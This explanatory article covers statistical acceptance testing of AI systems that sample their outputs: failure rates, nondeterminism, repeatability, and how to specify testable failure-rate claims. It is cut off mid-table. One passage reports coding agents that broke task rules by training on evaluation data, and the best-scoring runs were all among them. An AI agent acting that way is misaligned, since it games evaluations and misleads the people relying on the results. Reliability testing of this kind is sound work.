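# Certifying AI systems with sampled outputs by statistical acceptance testing

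## Why a system that samples its outputs has a failure rate

In statistical acceptance testing, a tester tries out a sample of a product, counts the failures, and accepts or rejects the product by a rule fixed in advance. Manufacturers have long used this method on batches of parts. It also suits AI systems that produce text, code or actions by drawing at random from many possible outputs. Such a system can answer a question correctly and then, without having changed, answer it wrongly a minute later. A tester therefore cannot promise that the system will repeat the answer it gave in the test, but can establish an upper limit on how often the system fails.

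### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and an illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end of the text.

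Because every token joins the input for the next step, the probability of a whole output is a product. Write x for the input and y₁, y₂, …, y_L for the tokens of the output y. Then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

In the textbook example, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A system's *output distribution* for an input is the full list of possible outputs, each with its probability. An early draw can matter a great deal because every later probability depends on it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) studied coding agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small difference grew into a different approach to the problem.

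*Temperature* is a setting that controls how often the system draws less probable tokens. The network gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Temperature divides the scores before that step. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the token "all" has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four candidates all have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and the result is *greedy decoding*, which always chooses the most probable next token instead of drawing one.

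Greedy decoding, which in theory always produces the same output for the same input, is a poor solution to this problem. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text is generic and repetitive, which is why practitioners mostly sample. Some commercial models no longer offer the choice. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a documentation page for a model that Anthropic launched in April 2026, states that the temperature setting is unsupported from that model on. Microsoft's documentation likewise lists temperature as unsupported for OpenAI reasoning models such as o3. The AWS page adds that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical responses. Small numerical differences between runs can change which token is chosen.

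Lowering the temperature does not necessarily reduce failures either. Suppose that, in the example above, every continuation starting with "all" were wrong and every other one right. The chance of failure would then rise from 44% at temperature 1 to 59% at 0.5, and greedy decoding would fail every time.

### From single outputs to a failure rate

Testers must define a failure before they can count failures. For ordinary software, they can often write down the one expected output. That rarely works for a system that samples its outputs, because the same query may draw different and equally acceptable responses, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out. Testers therefore use a yes/no label, f(x, y), which is 1 if output y is a failure for input x and 0 if it is acceptable. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck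 and colleagues, 2026) allows the label to come from a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The mathematics is the same in each case, as long as every output gets exactly one of the two labels. For an agent, the "output" can be the whole run, including the files it changed.

The *per-input failure probability* q(x) is the chance that one sampled output for input x is a failure. It is the total probability of all the failing outputs:

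q(x) = Σ P(y | x) · f(x, y), summed over all possible outputs y.

Nobody can compute this sum in full, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible outputs of just twenty tokens. The practical alternative is to run the system repeatedly on x and count the failures.

The settings are part of what the count measures. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled replies to one fixed prompt, they saw no harmful reply at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. (Seeing none does not make q(x) zero at the lower setting. It makes q(x) probably small.)

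A deployed system meets many inputs, some far more often than others. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of inputs in actual use, and the *overall failure rate* p is the average of q(x) over that profile, which statisticians write as p = E[q(x)]. Take an invented shop assistant that only ever receives three questions:

| Input | Share of use | q(x) | Share × q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
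| "Where is my order?" | 70% | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| "Can I return an opened item?" | 25% | 0.02 | 0.0050 |
| "I paid with a voucher. How do I get a refund?" | 5% | 0.30 | 0.0150 |
| All use | 100% | | p = 0.0207 |

The assistant fails on about 2.1% of the questions it receives. The voucher question makes up one-twentieth of the traffic but causes 72% of the failures. A tester who gave the three questions equal weight would get an average failure rate of 10.7%, about five times the rate customers experience. If a larger share of customers had vouchers, p would rise without any change to the assistant.

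A system can have an overall failure rate even without sampling. If it always gives the same output for the same input, q(x) is 0 or 1 for every x, and p is the share of use that falls on the inputs it gets wrong. Sampling also allows values of q(x) between 0 and 1, which cause problems for the usual way of testing software.

### The one-run assumption

Conventional software testers run each test case once and assume that a test that passes will pass again until someone changes the code. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) splits this into two assumptions, that the same input produces the same output and that a test either passes or fails. It argues that testers of an agent must instead ask whether it passes with sufficient probability.

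Real software does not always meet the assumption. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it passes at least once and fails at least once in repeated runs on the same code under the same conditions, which is the definition used in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026). Bhardwaj cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flakiness. But programmers treat a flaky test as a defect and try to get rid of it, so the assumption is still the standard they try to meet.

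A sampling system may have nothing to repair in that sense. Any test on an input with q(x) strictly between 0 and 1 will prove flaky if someone runs it often enough. The chance of seeing both results in n independent runs is 1 − q(x)ⁿ − (1 − q(x))ⁿ. For the question about the opened item, where q(x) = 0.02, five runs would expose the flakiness less than 10% of the time.

A conventional test suite would run each of the shop assistant's three questions once. All three pass with probability 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.70, or about 69%, so two runs of the suite on the same assistant would give different overall results about 43% of the time. The voucher question, with q(x) = 0.30, passes a single run 70% of the time, and a question with q(x) = 0.01 passes 99% of the time. Because both are likely to pass, a single pass does little to show which failure rate a question has.

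Measurements on real models show how much the results of one run and many runs can differ. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one greedy reply to each. When it gave 10,000 sampled replies to each at temperature 1, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. A request counts toward the 74% if even one of its 10,000 replies was labelled harmful, so a single error by the labelling program could also include it. Even so, a tester who had seen only the single replies would have judged nearly all these requests safe. Rare failures also add up in use. At a million queries a day, a system with a one-in-a-million failure probability fails once a day on average.

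One run can mislead even when failures are common. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. These three figures would be identical if the agent either always or never solved each task. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would solve about 88% of them at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% all five times. The measured figures fall between these two cases, so q(x) varies from task to task and lies strictly between 0 and 1 for many of them. Five attempts would give a mixture of successes and failures on about 37% of tasks.

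Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) write in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that "one run is a draw". They had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-and-model pairings 52 times under fixed settings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on a file reserved for evaluation. The pooled failure rate was therefore 3.2%, so a team trying one run would most likely have seen a compliant one. A team that made many runs and kept the best might have chosen one that broke the rules, because the seven highest-scoring runs all did.

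### The acceptance test and its conclusion

A single pass is weak evidence, so an *acceptance test* uses many runs and a rule, fixed in advance, for accepting or rejecting the system based on the number of failures. Its conclusion has the form "the failure rate is at most p₀, with 95% confidence", where p₀ is the highest rate the buyer or regulator will tolerate.

Suppose p₀ is 1%. The tester draws 300 inputs at random from the operational profile, runs the system once on each, labels the outputs, and accepts the system only if there are no failures. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of passing, and a worse system has a smaller chance. The tester uses 300 inputs to keep this chance under 5%. The shop assistant, with a failure rate of 2.07%, would pass about once in 500 tries. So when a system passes, either its failure rate is at most 1% or an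 event with a probability below 5% has occurred.

The arithmetic is reliable only to the extent that runs do not influence one another, inputs resemble those in use, and labels are correct. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence.

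"95% confidence" describes the procedure. If testers repeated the whole test many times with fresh inputs and outputs and computed a bound each time, at least 95% of those bounds would contain the true rate. The true rate is fixed, but the bound varies with the failures that turn up in each test. Nazeri and colleagues give their intervals for a single prompt the same guarantee.

The probability that an accepted system has a failure rate below 1% depends on how good the submitted systems tend to be, which the test does not measure. The statement therefore does not mean that this probability is 95%. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 systems, each with a true failure rate of 2%. About two will pass by luck. Both acceptances will be wrong, even though the test worked as designed and accepted far fewer than 5% of the bad systems.

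A rejection also doesn't prove that a system's failure rate is above the limit. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 300 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time. For such cases, Bhardwaj includes a third verdict, "inconclusive", which applies when there are too few runs to decide either way.

Finally, the bound applies to p, the average over all use, and raising the confidence level, even to 99.9%, would not make it apply to q(x) for any particular input. If the shop's limit were 3%, its assistant would easily meet it, but customers with vouchers would still get a wrong answer three times in ten.

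## Does the system have to repeat itself exactly?

A system can pass the acceptance test described above even if it answers the same question differently from one run to the next. Switching off random sampling does not make a language model fully repeatable, though many engineers want repeatability so that they can check an answer once and rely on it from then on. Even a system that repeats itself exactly can fail just as often as one that does not.

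### Variation that remains without sampling

Sampling tokens at random varies the output by design, and developers can remove this variation by choosing greedy decoding if their provider allows it. The computer's arithmetic can also cause unintended variation in the output, even under greedy decoding.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes requests from many users in a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores on a busy server and on a quiet one. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can decide a near-tie. *Stochastic CHAOS*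 (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing the text "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". In one run, "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, so greedy decoding picks "eggs". In another, rounding swaps the two figures, so greedy decoding picks "butter" and every later token builds on a different text.

For the 2025 blog post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *LLM-42* when they ran 350 requests one at a time and then again amid other traffic. The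 two versions of a text commonly matched for hundreds of tokens but had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

So q(x) can lie between 0 and 1 even under greedy decoding. Systems that sample are less affected. In the recipe example, rounding changes the chance of "eggs" from 0.500 to 0.499 if the program samples, but from 1 to 0 if it decodes greedily. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which accuracy on the same tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. A tester who tests a greedy system on an idle server may therefore measure a different failure rate from the one customers experience on a busy server.

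### Three levels of repeatability

People who ask for a repeatable system may want quite different things. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- *Bit-exact determinism* means that the same input always gives exactly the same output, bit for bit. It requires a fixed order of additions, the same hardware and software versions, and no unannounced updates to the model.
- *Distributional reproducibility* means that the output distribution stays the same between runs, even though single outputs differ.
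- *Semantic stability* means that outputs may differ in wording but keep the same meaning or task result.

The Feynman texts are not bit-exact, but they are semantically stable where they first differ, since Queens is part of New York City. The shop assistant from the previous section answers the voucher question wrongly 30% of the time. As long as that rate stays the same, the assistant is distributionally reproducible, but two customers who ask the same question can get contradictory answers. A system can therefore be distributionally reproducible without being semantically stable, even though Joshi and colleagues call semantic stability the weakest of the three levels.

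Testers can check distributional reproducibility by counting outcomes over repeated runs. If the assistant got the voucher question wrong in 300 of 1,000 runs last week and in 400 of 1,000 this week, something about the system has probably changed, because chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap. An acceptance test depends on this level of reproducibility, since a bound on p is useful only if the deployed system keeps the output distributions it had in the test.

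### The case for exact repeatability

Suppose a system gives someone a dangerous instruction. A log records what the system produced, but an investigator will also want to know why. The natural way to find out is to rerun the system on the same input, examine its internal calculations, and then change one part of the input to see whether the instruction disappears. If the failure had a probability of one in a thousand, the investigator would need a thousand runs on average to see it again, but only one with bit-exact determinism.

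Programmers want exact repeatability for similar reasons. Some software faults appear only at particular batch sizes, and Gond and colleagues point out that deterministic outputs help developers isolate them. Repeatability also simplifies regression tests, which check that a change to a program has not broken anything, because any difference in output must then come from the change rather than from chance.

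Safety-critical fields have long demanded predictable behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says that in these fields "variance is a liability". Flight software and nuclear reactor protection systems must respond deterministically, because good average performance is not enough if nobody can predict the next response. The paper also gives a commercial example, in which an airline's AI agent might approve a refund request on three attempts out of five and deny it on the other two. Two customers with identical cases would then get different decisions, which could expose the airline to legal claims.

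Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running 15 models five times on each task in two collections of agent tasks. They set the temperature to zero where they could and still found low consistency in all the models. Arithmetic was probably not the only cause, since the reasoning models had no temperature setting and ran with their providers' defaults. The consistency score for a task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Because a high score doesn't imply a low failure rate, a buyer who wants both consistency and a low failure rate must test for both.

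Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should not accept any numerical variation. It calls the view that a little more randomness does no harm in an already probabilistic system "defeatism". Joshi and colleagues, who disagree with the company, say it treats nondeterminism as a bug to fix. The company's engineers rewrote the operations in which the order of additions depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman texts then came out identical. In a separate test, the new code increased the time a server took to handle 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, although the engineers had made little effort to optimise it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a popular open-source program for running language models, adopted the method later the same month.

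The company also has evidence that tiny numerical differences can make training fail. In a reinforcement learning experiment, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, the software that generated the outputs and the software that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities. The model's rewards collapsed partway through training, but not when the two programs' arithmetic matched exactly. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse, so exact arithmetic was not the only remedy.

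### The case against

Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible outputs, and someone who sees only one output per input learns little about the others. They report that evaluations based on a single deterministic output miss some of a model's abilities and weaknesses. Models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard wording often failed when the experimenters rephrased or reordered the request. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning got worse when every line had to be the same. Rare dangerous outputs went unnoticed until the experimenters took many samples, which fits the large gap that Angell and colleagues found between greedy and repeated sampled replies. They also argue that determinism is a security risk, because an attacker who finds a request that defeats a deterministic system can reuse it with the same result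 every time.

These are good arguments against judging a model by one greedy output. They are weaker against exact repeatability, because Joshi and colleagues count switching off sampling as part of bit-exact determinism. Software can make sampling repeatable, as LLM-42 does, and a tester can then take as many different samples as before. Joshi and colleagues also describe bit-exact determinism as extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits. They disagree with Thinking Machines Lab mostly over whether determinism should be the default goal.

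Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, consider regulated software development, where an organisation must be able to justify each approved version of a program. They suggest letting a coding agent work however it likes between two approved versions, but approving its result as the next version only if it passes an "exit check". The organisation fixes the conditions of this check before the agent starts, and the agent cannot alter them. Two results count as equivalent if they agree on every property that matters to later steps, such as test results and links to other programs.

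In the main example, an agent has to make a payment program reject invalid bank account numbers. One run produces working code that passes every check. A second run's code also works but uses an outside library that is not on the approved list, so it fails the check. A third run solves the problem with differently structured code and passes. The organisation can accept either the first or the third result, because the difference between them does not matter. It keeps a record of the starting version, the settings, the agent's steps and the check results, so auditors can see why it approved a change without having to reproduce the agent's output token by token.

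The scheme guarantees that no unchecked result gets through, but not that the approved version will be the same every time, because several different results may satisfy the conditions. As the authors acknowledge, this guarantee is only as good as the check. If nobody has specified whether account numbers may contain lowercase letters, for example, two approved versions may treat them differently. Actions with immediate outside effects, such as sending a payment, need to be checked beforehand because they may be impossible to undo. An exit check will also let some faulty results through, and the organisation still needs to know how often, a statistical question that the scheme leaves open.

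### Determinism for selected requests

Exact repeatability slows a server down, and most requests do not need it. Gond and colleagues therefore built LLM-42, a system that provides it only for requests whose sender asks for it. It works in three steps:

1. The server generates a run of tokens in the ordinary way, in whatever batches are fastest.
2. It passes those tokens through the model again, this time in a group of fixed size, so that the additions always take place in the same order.
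3. It releases the tokens on which both passes agree. At the first disagreement, it keeps the token from the second pass, discards everything after it, and carries on from there.

The second pass is cheap because a model can check many existing tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new ones one at a time. Disagreements are also uncommon, and more than half of the requests in one trial finished without any. The authors measured the cost with eleven simultaneous requests to Llama-3.1-8B, only one of which needed a repeatable output:

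| Method | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| No repeatability for any request | 931 |
| LLM-42, for the one request that needs it | 911 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, for all eleven | 415 |

LLM-42 reduced the server's speed by about 2% in this case, and SGLang's deterministic mode reduced it by more than half. The gap was smaller in longer trials with eight kinds of workload, where SGLang's mode reduced speed by between 24% and 36%. When every request needed a repeatable output, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's mode on seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. These figures come from one fairly small model, so the slowdown for a much larger one could be different.

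LLM-42 can also repeat sampled outputs. Programs usually get their random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. LLM-42 uses SGLang's sampling method, which generates a random amount from the seed for each possible next token, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. If the random amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, this method picks each token with exactly the right probability.

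Anyone who has a record of the input, the seed and the settings can then reproduce the output, provided the arithmetic is also reproducible. Otherwise, rounding differences can change which option wins a near-tie between these totals, just as they can with ordinary scores. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI gave its customers a seed setting but promised only "mostly consistent" outputs.

### Repeatability and the failure rate

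Replay helps investigators, but it does not make failures rarer. Suppose a system gives output g(x, s) for input x with seed s. If every request gets a new random seed, the share of seeds for which g(x, s) is a failure is q(x). Recording the seeds does not change q(x) or its average p.

A developer could instead use one seed for every request, so that each input always gets the same output. For the shop assistant, this would be a gamble. If the seed affects the three questions independently, there is a 69% chance that it gives acceptable answers to all of them, which would make p zero. There is a 30% chance that it gives a wrong answer to the voucher question, and p would then be at least 5%. The average over all possible seeds is still 2.07%. With thousands of different questions, good and bad luck would largely cancel out, and p would be close to its old value for almost any seed. (A developer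 who tried many seeds and kept the one with the best test results would need new questions to measure p fairly.)

Greedy decoding can raise or lower p. If customers will receive greedy outputs, the tester should measure the failure rate of greedy outputs, because the rate for sampled outputs describes a different system. Suppose the greedy shop assistant answers the first two questions correctly and the voucher question wrongly. Its failure rate is 5%, more than twice the rate with sampling. Every customer with a voucher gets a wrong answer, and asking again does not help. With sampling, 70% of these customers get a right answer on the first attempt and 91% within two attempts.

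Rabanser and colleagues see an advantage in failures that repeat. If two systems are equally accurate and one of them always fails on the same tasks, its developers can identify those tasks and either fix the problem or keep the system away from them. This helps when the same inputs come back word for word, as they may in an automated process. Customers, however, phrase the same request in many ways. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", and found that some models handled such rewording much worse than others. A deterministic system that handles one phrasing correctly may get another wrong every time it appears.

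Conventional software has the same difficulty. Engineers have modelled software failures as random events since the 1970s, even though a payroll program, for example, normally gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Such a program contains faults that only certain inputs trigger, and nobody can predict when a user will enter those inputs, so the failures look random. If these inputs make up 0.1% of use, the program fails about once in every thousand uses.

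The mathematics of the acceptance test is therefore the same for both kinds of system, and the test with 300 inputs gives the same protection. Each input drawn from the operational profile has probability p of causing a failure, whether q(x) is always 0 or 1 or lies in between. Determinism would remove the need for statistics only if testers could check every input the system might receive.

### What aviation regulators have written

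Aviation has traditionally required deterministic software, so its regulators have had to consider how AI fits in. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned AI", which no longer changes once it is in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. It describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic algorithms". In a briefing titled *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, the agency's chief scientist for AI writes that "Learned AI creates deterministic algorithms" (Pham, 2024).

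Both statements contrast a finished system with one that is still learning. Neither fits a language model that has finished learning but samples its outputs. Such a model is fixed, because its internal numbers no longer change, but it is not deterministic. The FAA's wording is also not entirely consistent. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the agency says it may need criteria for choosing test methods that suit the "stochastic [random] nature of AI". It also lists a proposed industry standard, still without a date, for validating some learned AI as a "black box", without relying on an explanation of its inner workings. A statistical acceptance test would suit that approach.

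The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also refers to randomness in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. It lists as a challenge the difficulty of understanding how these systems behave, given their "stochastic origin" and complexity. The phrase seems to refer to how developers train models, not to sampling when the models are in use. Issue 02 covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and begins to cover unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. EASA left generative AI based on large language models to later issues. For now, applicants may not use supervised learning at the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels, which apply to the most critical components, and unsupervised learning faces a stricter limit. EASA has since proposed an Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems.

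EASA's formal rulemaking began with the proposal NPA 2025-07, which EASA describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA's short summary of the proposal does not mention determinism. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal follows the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, and EASA opened it to public comment for three months.

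### How much repeatability each purpose needs

| Purpose | Level needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing what a system did in an incident | None, with a complete log | The log contains the output |
| Replaying an incident to find its cause | Bit-exact determinism, plus the recorded seed if the system samples | A rare failure may not occur again by chance |
| Debugging | Bit-exact determinism | Random changes can hide the effect of a fault |
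| Regression tests that compare exact outputs | Bit-exact determinism | Any difference must come from the change to the program |
| Regression tests that compare failure rates | Distributional reproducibility | Rates can be compared even if single outputs differ |
| Accepting a system on a bound on its failure rate | Distributional reproducibility | The bound applies only while the failure rate stays the same |
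| Treating customers with identical cases alike | Semantic stability | The decision matters and the wording does not |
| Approving an AI agent's work in a regulated process | None for the agent's steps, but a fixed exit check | Only checked results take effect |
| Brainstorming and creative writing | Distributional reproducibility at most | Users want different outputs |
| Flight-critical software under traditional rules | Bit-exact determinism | Regulators require deterministic execution |

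## Writing a failure-rate claim that can be tested

The claim "the failure rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence" can't be tested as written because it doesn't specify the kind of failure, the inputs, or the version of the system. Two testers who guessed these differently could get very different results from the same product. The claim's writer therefore has to settle six things before testing starts: what counts as a failure, what counts as one trial, the operational profile, the tolerated rate, the confidence level, and the exact system under test.

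A hypothetical AI assistant drafts replies to a pharmacy chain's customers. It receives 100,000 queries a day through the chain's website, and staff check each draft before sending it. The company will tolerate dangerous advice in at most 1 in 10,000 drafts.

### What counts as a failure

Ordinary software fails when it departs from its specification. Language models have no specification of this kind, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, and researchers have not agreed on another definition of failure. The people who write the claim must therefore define failure themselves, and their definition can make the measured rate several times higher or lower.

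Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, shows how large the effect can be. The method borrows its name from electronics, where engineers run hardware under heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. Broadwater took 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and privacy violations, and sent each one 100 times to each model at a temperature of zero. Another language model then gave each of the 9,000 replies per model a single label. Broadwater counted failures under three definitions. The strict one covers only harmful content, the medium one adds replies that fail to refuse a harmful request, and the broad one also adds gibberish. Scaled up to 100,000 queries, the estimated numbers of incidents were:

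| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Medium | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Broad | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse under all three definitions, but how much worse depends heavily on which one the buyer picks. Gemma failed to refuse in 14% of its replies and produced almost no gibberish, whereas GPT-OSS nearly always refused but produced gibberish 6% of the time. GPT-OSS would meet a 2% limit under the medium definition, but its failure rate would be almost four times that limit under the broad one.

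The medium definition is also harsher than it sounds. Under Broadwater's labelling instructions, a reply counts as a failure to refuse if it answers a harmful request with safe or academic material but never explicitly declines. Some buyers would accept such a reply, and for them Gemma's true failure rate lies between the strict and medium figures.

The two models scored almost the same on a conventional benchmark with three replies per prompt, at 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS. Broadwater attributes the contrast to the extra repetitions, but repetition makes an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Under the paper's scoring table, which gives half a point for a failure to refuse, Gemma's 9,000 labels would produce a score of about 0.88. Some difference in how the two evaluations scored replies seems a more likely explanation.

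The broad definition counts gibberish and dangerous instructions together, although they differ greatly in severity. The pharmacy's staff would spot gibberish at once but might miss a wrong dose. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly distinguish reliability from safety, since a system can fail often without hurting anyone, or fail rarely but catastrophically. A separate claim for each level of severity is better. The pharmacy could allow 1 useless draft in 100 but only 1 dangerous draft in 10,000.

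"Dangerous" needs a definition too. The company settles on any draft that could cause serious injury or death if the customer followed it, including a draft that leaves out a necessary warning. (Labellers will still make mistakes in applying the definition, which is a separate problem.)

### What counts as one trial

A failure rate can be per reply, per conversation, per task or per hour. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's replies is dangerous and each conversation contains ten replies. If the failures are independent, about 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a dangerous reply. A developer who quotes the per-reply rate to a buyer who is thinking of conversations makes the chatbot look ten times safer than it is.

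The calculations in acceptance testing also require trials to be independent. Replies within a conversation are not, because the model's earlier replies are part of the input for the next one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore count tasks, each of which may be a series of related prompts with a single goal, and assume that each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of the last. They took the idea from industrial software such as a nuclear power plant's protection system, where each sensor reading depends on the one before, so engineers treat a whole sequence of readings as one trial. For an AI agent, the trial is the whole run. If an agent carries memories from one task to the next, the tasks are no longer independent, and the method excludes such agents.

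Hours of operation can be misleading for the same reason. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a client who wants to use an existing operating system in a critical product and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. An operating system keeps information in memory from one hour to the next, so those hours are not separate trials. The only plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, with every input in between. There are far fewer such runs than hours, and the same sequence of inputs is unlikely to occur twice.

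The pharmacy has an easy choice. Each query opens a new session and leads to one draft, so a trial is one draft.

### The operational profile

Broadwater's figures refer to 100,000 queries like the 90 in the test, which came from a benchmark of risky requests. They do not mean that Gemma would fail on a fifth of ordinary traffic, and Broadwater says the estimates depend on the test conditions. Anyone writing a claim about a deployed system has to state which population of inputs it covers and how the tester will sample it.

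Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, lists three sources for the profile: discussions with stakeholders, the development work, and data from actual use. If these disagree, he suggests testing on several distributions. The pharmacy's task is simpler because it has logs. A random sample of all queries from the past four weeks will include common and rare questions in roughly their true proportions, without anyone having to list the question types in advance. A company with a new product has no logs and must rely on a pilot or on records from a similar service.

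Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in future use be identical to the distribution in the test. They point out that some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and that a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. If that combination never occurs in the test records but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will occasionally fail there, even though the inputs match in every other respect.

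A small mismatch matters most when the tolerated rate is low. If a share ε of future inputs is of a kind the test never included, and the system fails on all of them, the overall failure rate becomes (1 − ε)p + ε. For the pharmacy, suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and 0.1% of queries start to arrive in a language no customer used during the test period. If the system fails on all of these queries, the rate rises to about 11 in 10,000.

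No service that accepts free text can meet the requirement of identical distributions exactly, but a company that has written down its profile can at least notice when its customers no longer match it. The pharmacy's profile covers customers with real questions, so the pharmacy would need a separate claim for people who write messages to make the assistant fail.

### From severity and volume to a tolerated rate

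A tolerated failure rate should come from how much harm the owner or a regulator is prepared to accept. It equals the tolerated number of harmful events per day, divided by the number of trials per day, then divided by the chance that a failure leads to harm.

Suppose the pharmacy will accept one dangerous reply reaching a customer every ten days, and its staff catch 99 of every 100 dangerous drafts. The assistant can then produce up to ten dangerous drafts a day. With 100,000 drafts a day, that is 1 in 10,000, the company's limit. If staff caught only 90 in 100, the limit would have to drop to 1 in 100,000. If traffic doubled instead, the limit would have to be 1 in 20,000, unless the company accepted twice as many dangerous replies.

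Aviation regulators used the same kind of reasoning to reach their best-known limit, one failure in a billion flight hours, as the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recounts. When the British authorities certified Concorde, they started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

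The FAA still uses this figure as its limit for catastrophic failures. Its limits per flight hour are about 10⁻³ for minor failures, 10⁻⁵ for major, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. The FAA also warns that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if a single failure could lead to a catastrophe, or if experience indicates that the catastrophic failure can happen. Anyone who borrows the figure for an AI system is using one-hundredth of a total that came from the accident record of aircraft.

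IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four "safety integrity levels". Level 4 is the most demanding. (The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next.) Each level has two bands:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
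|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
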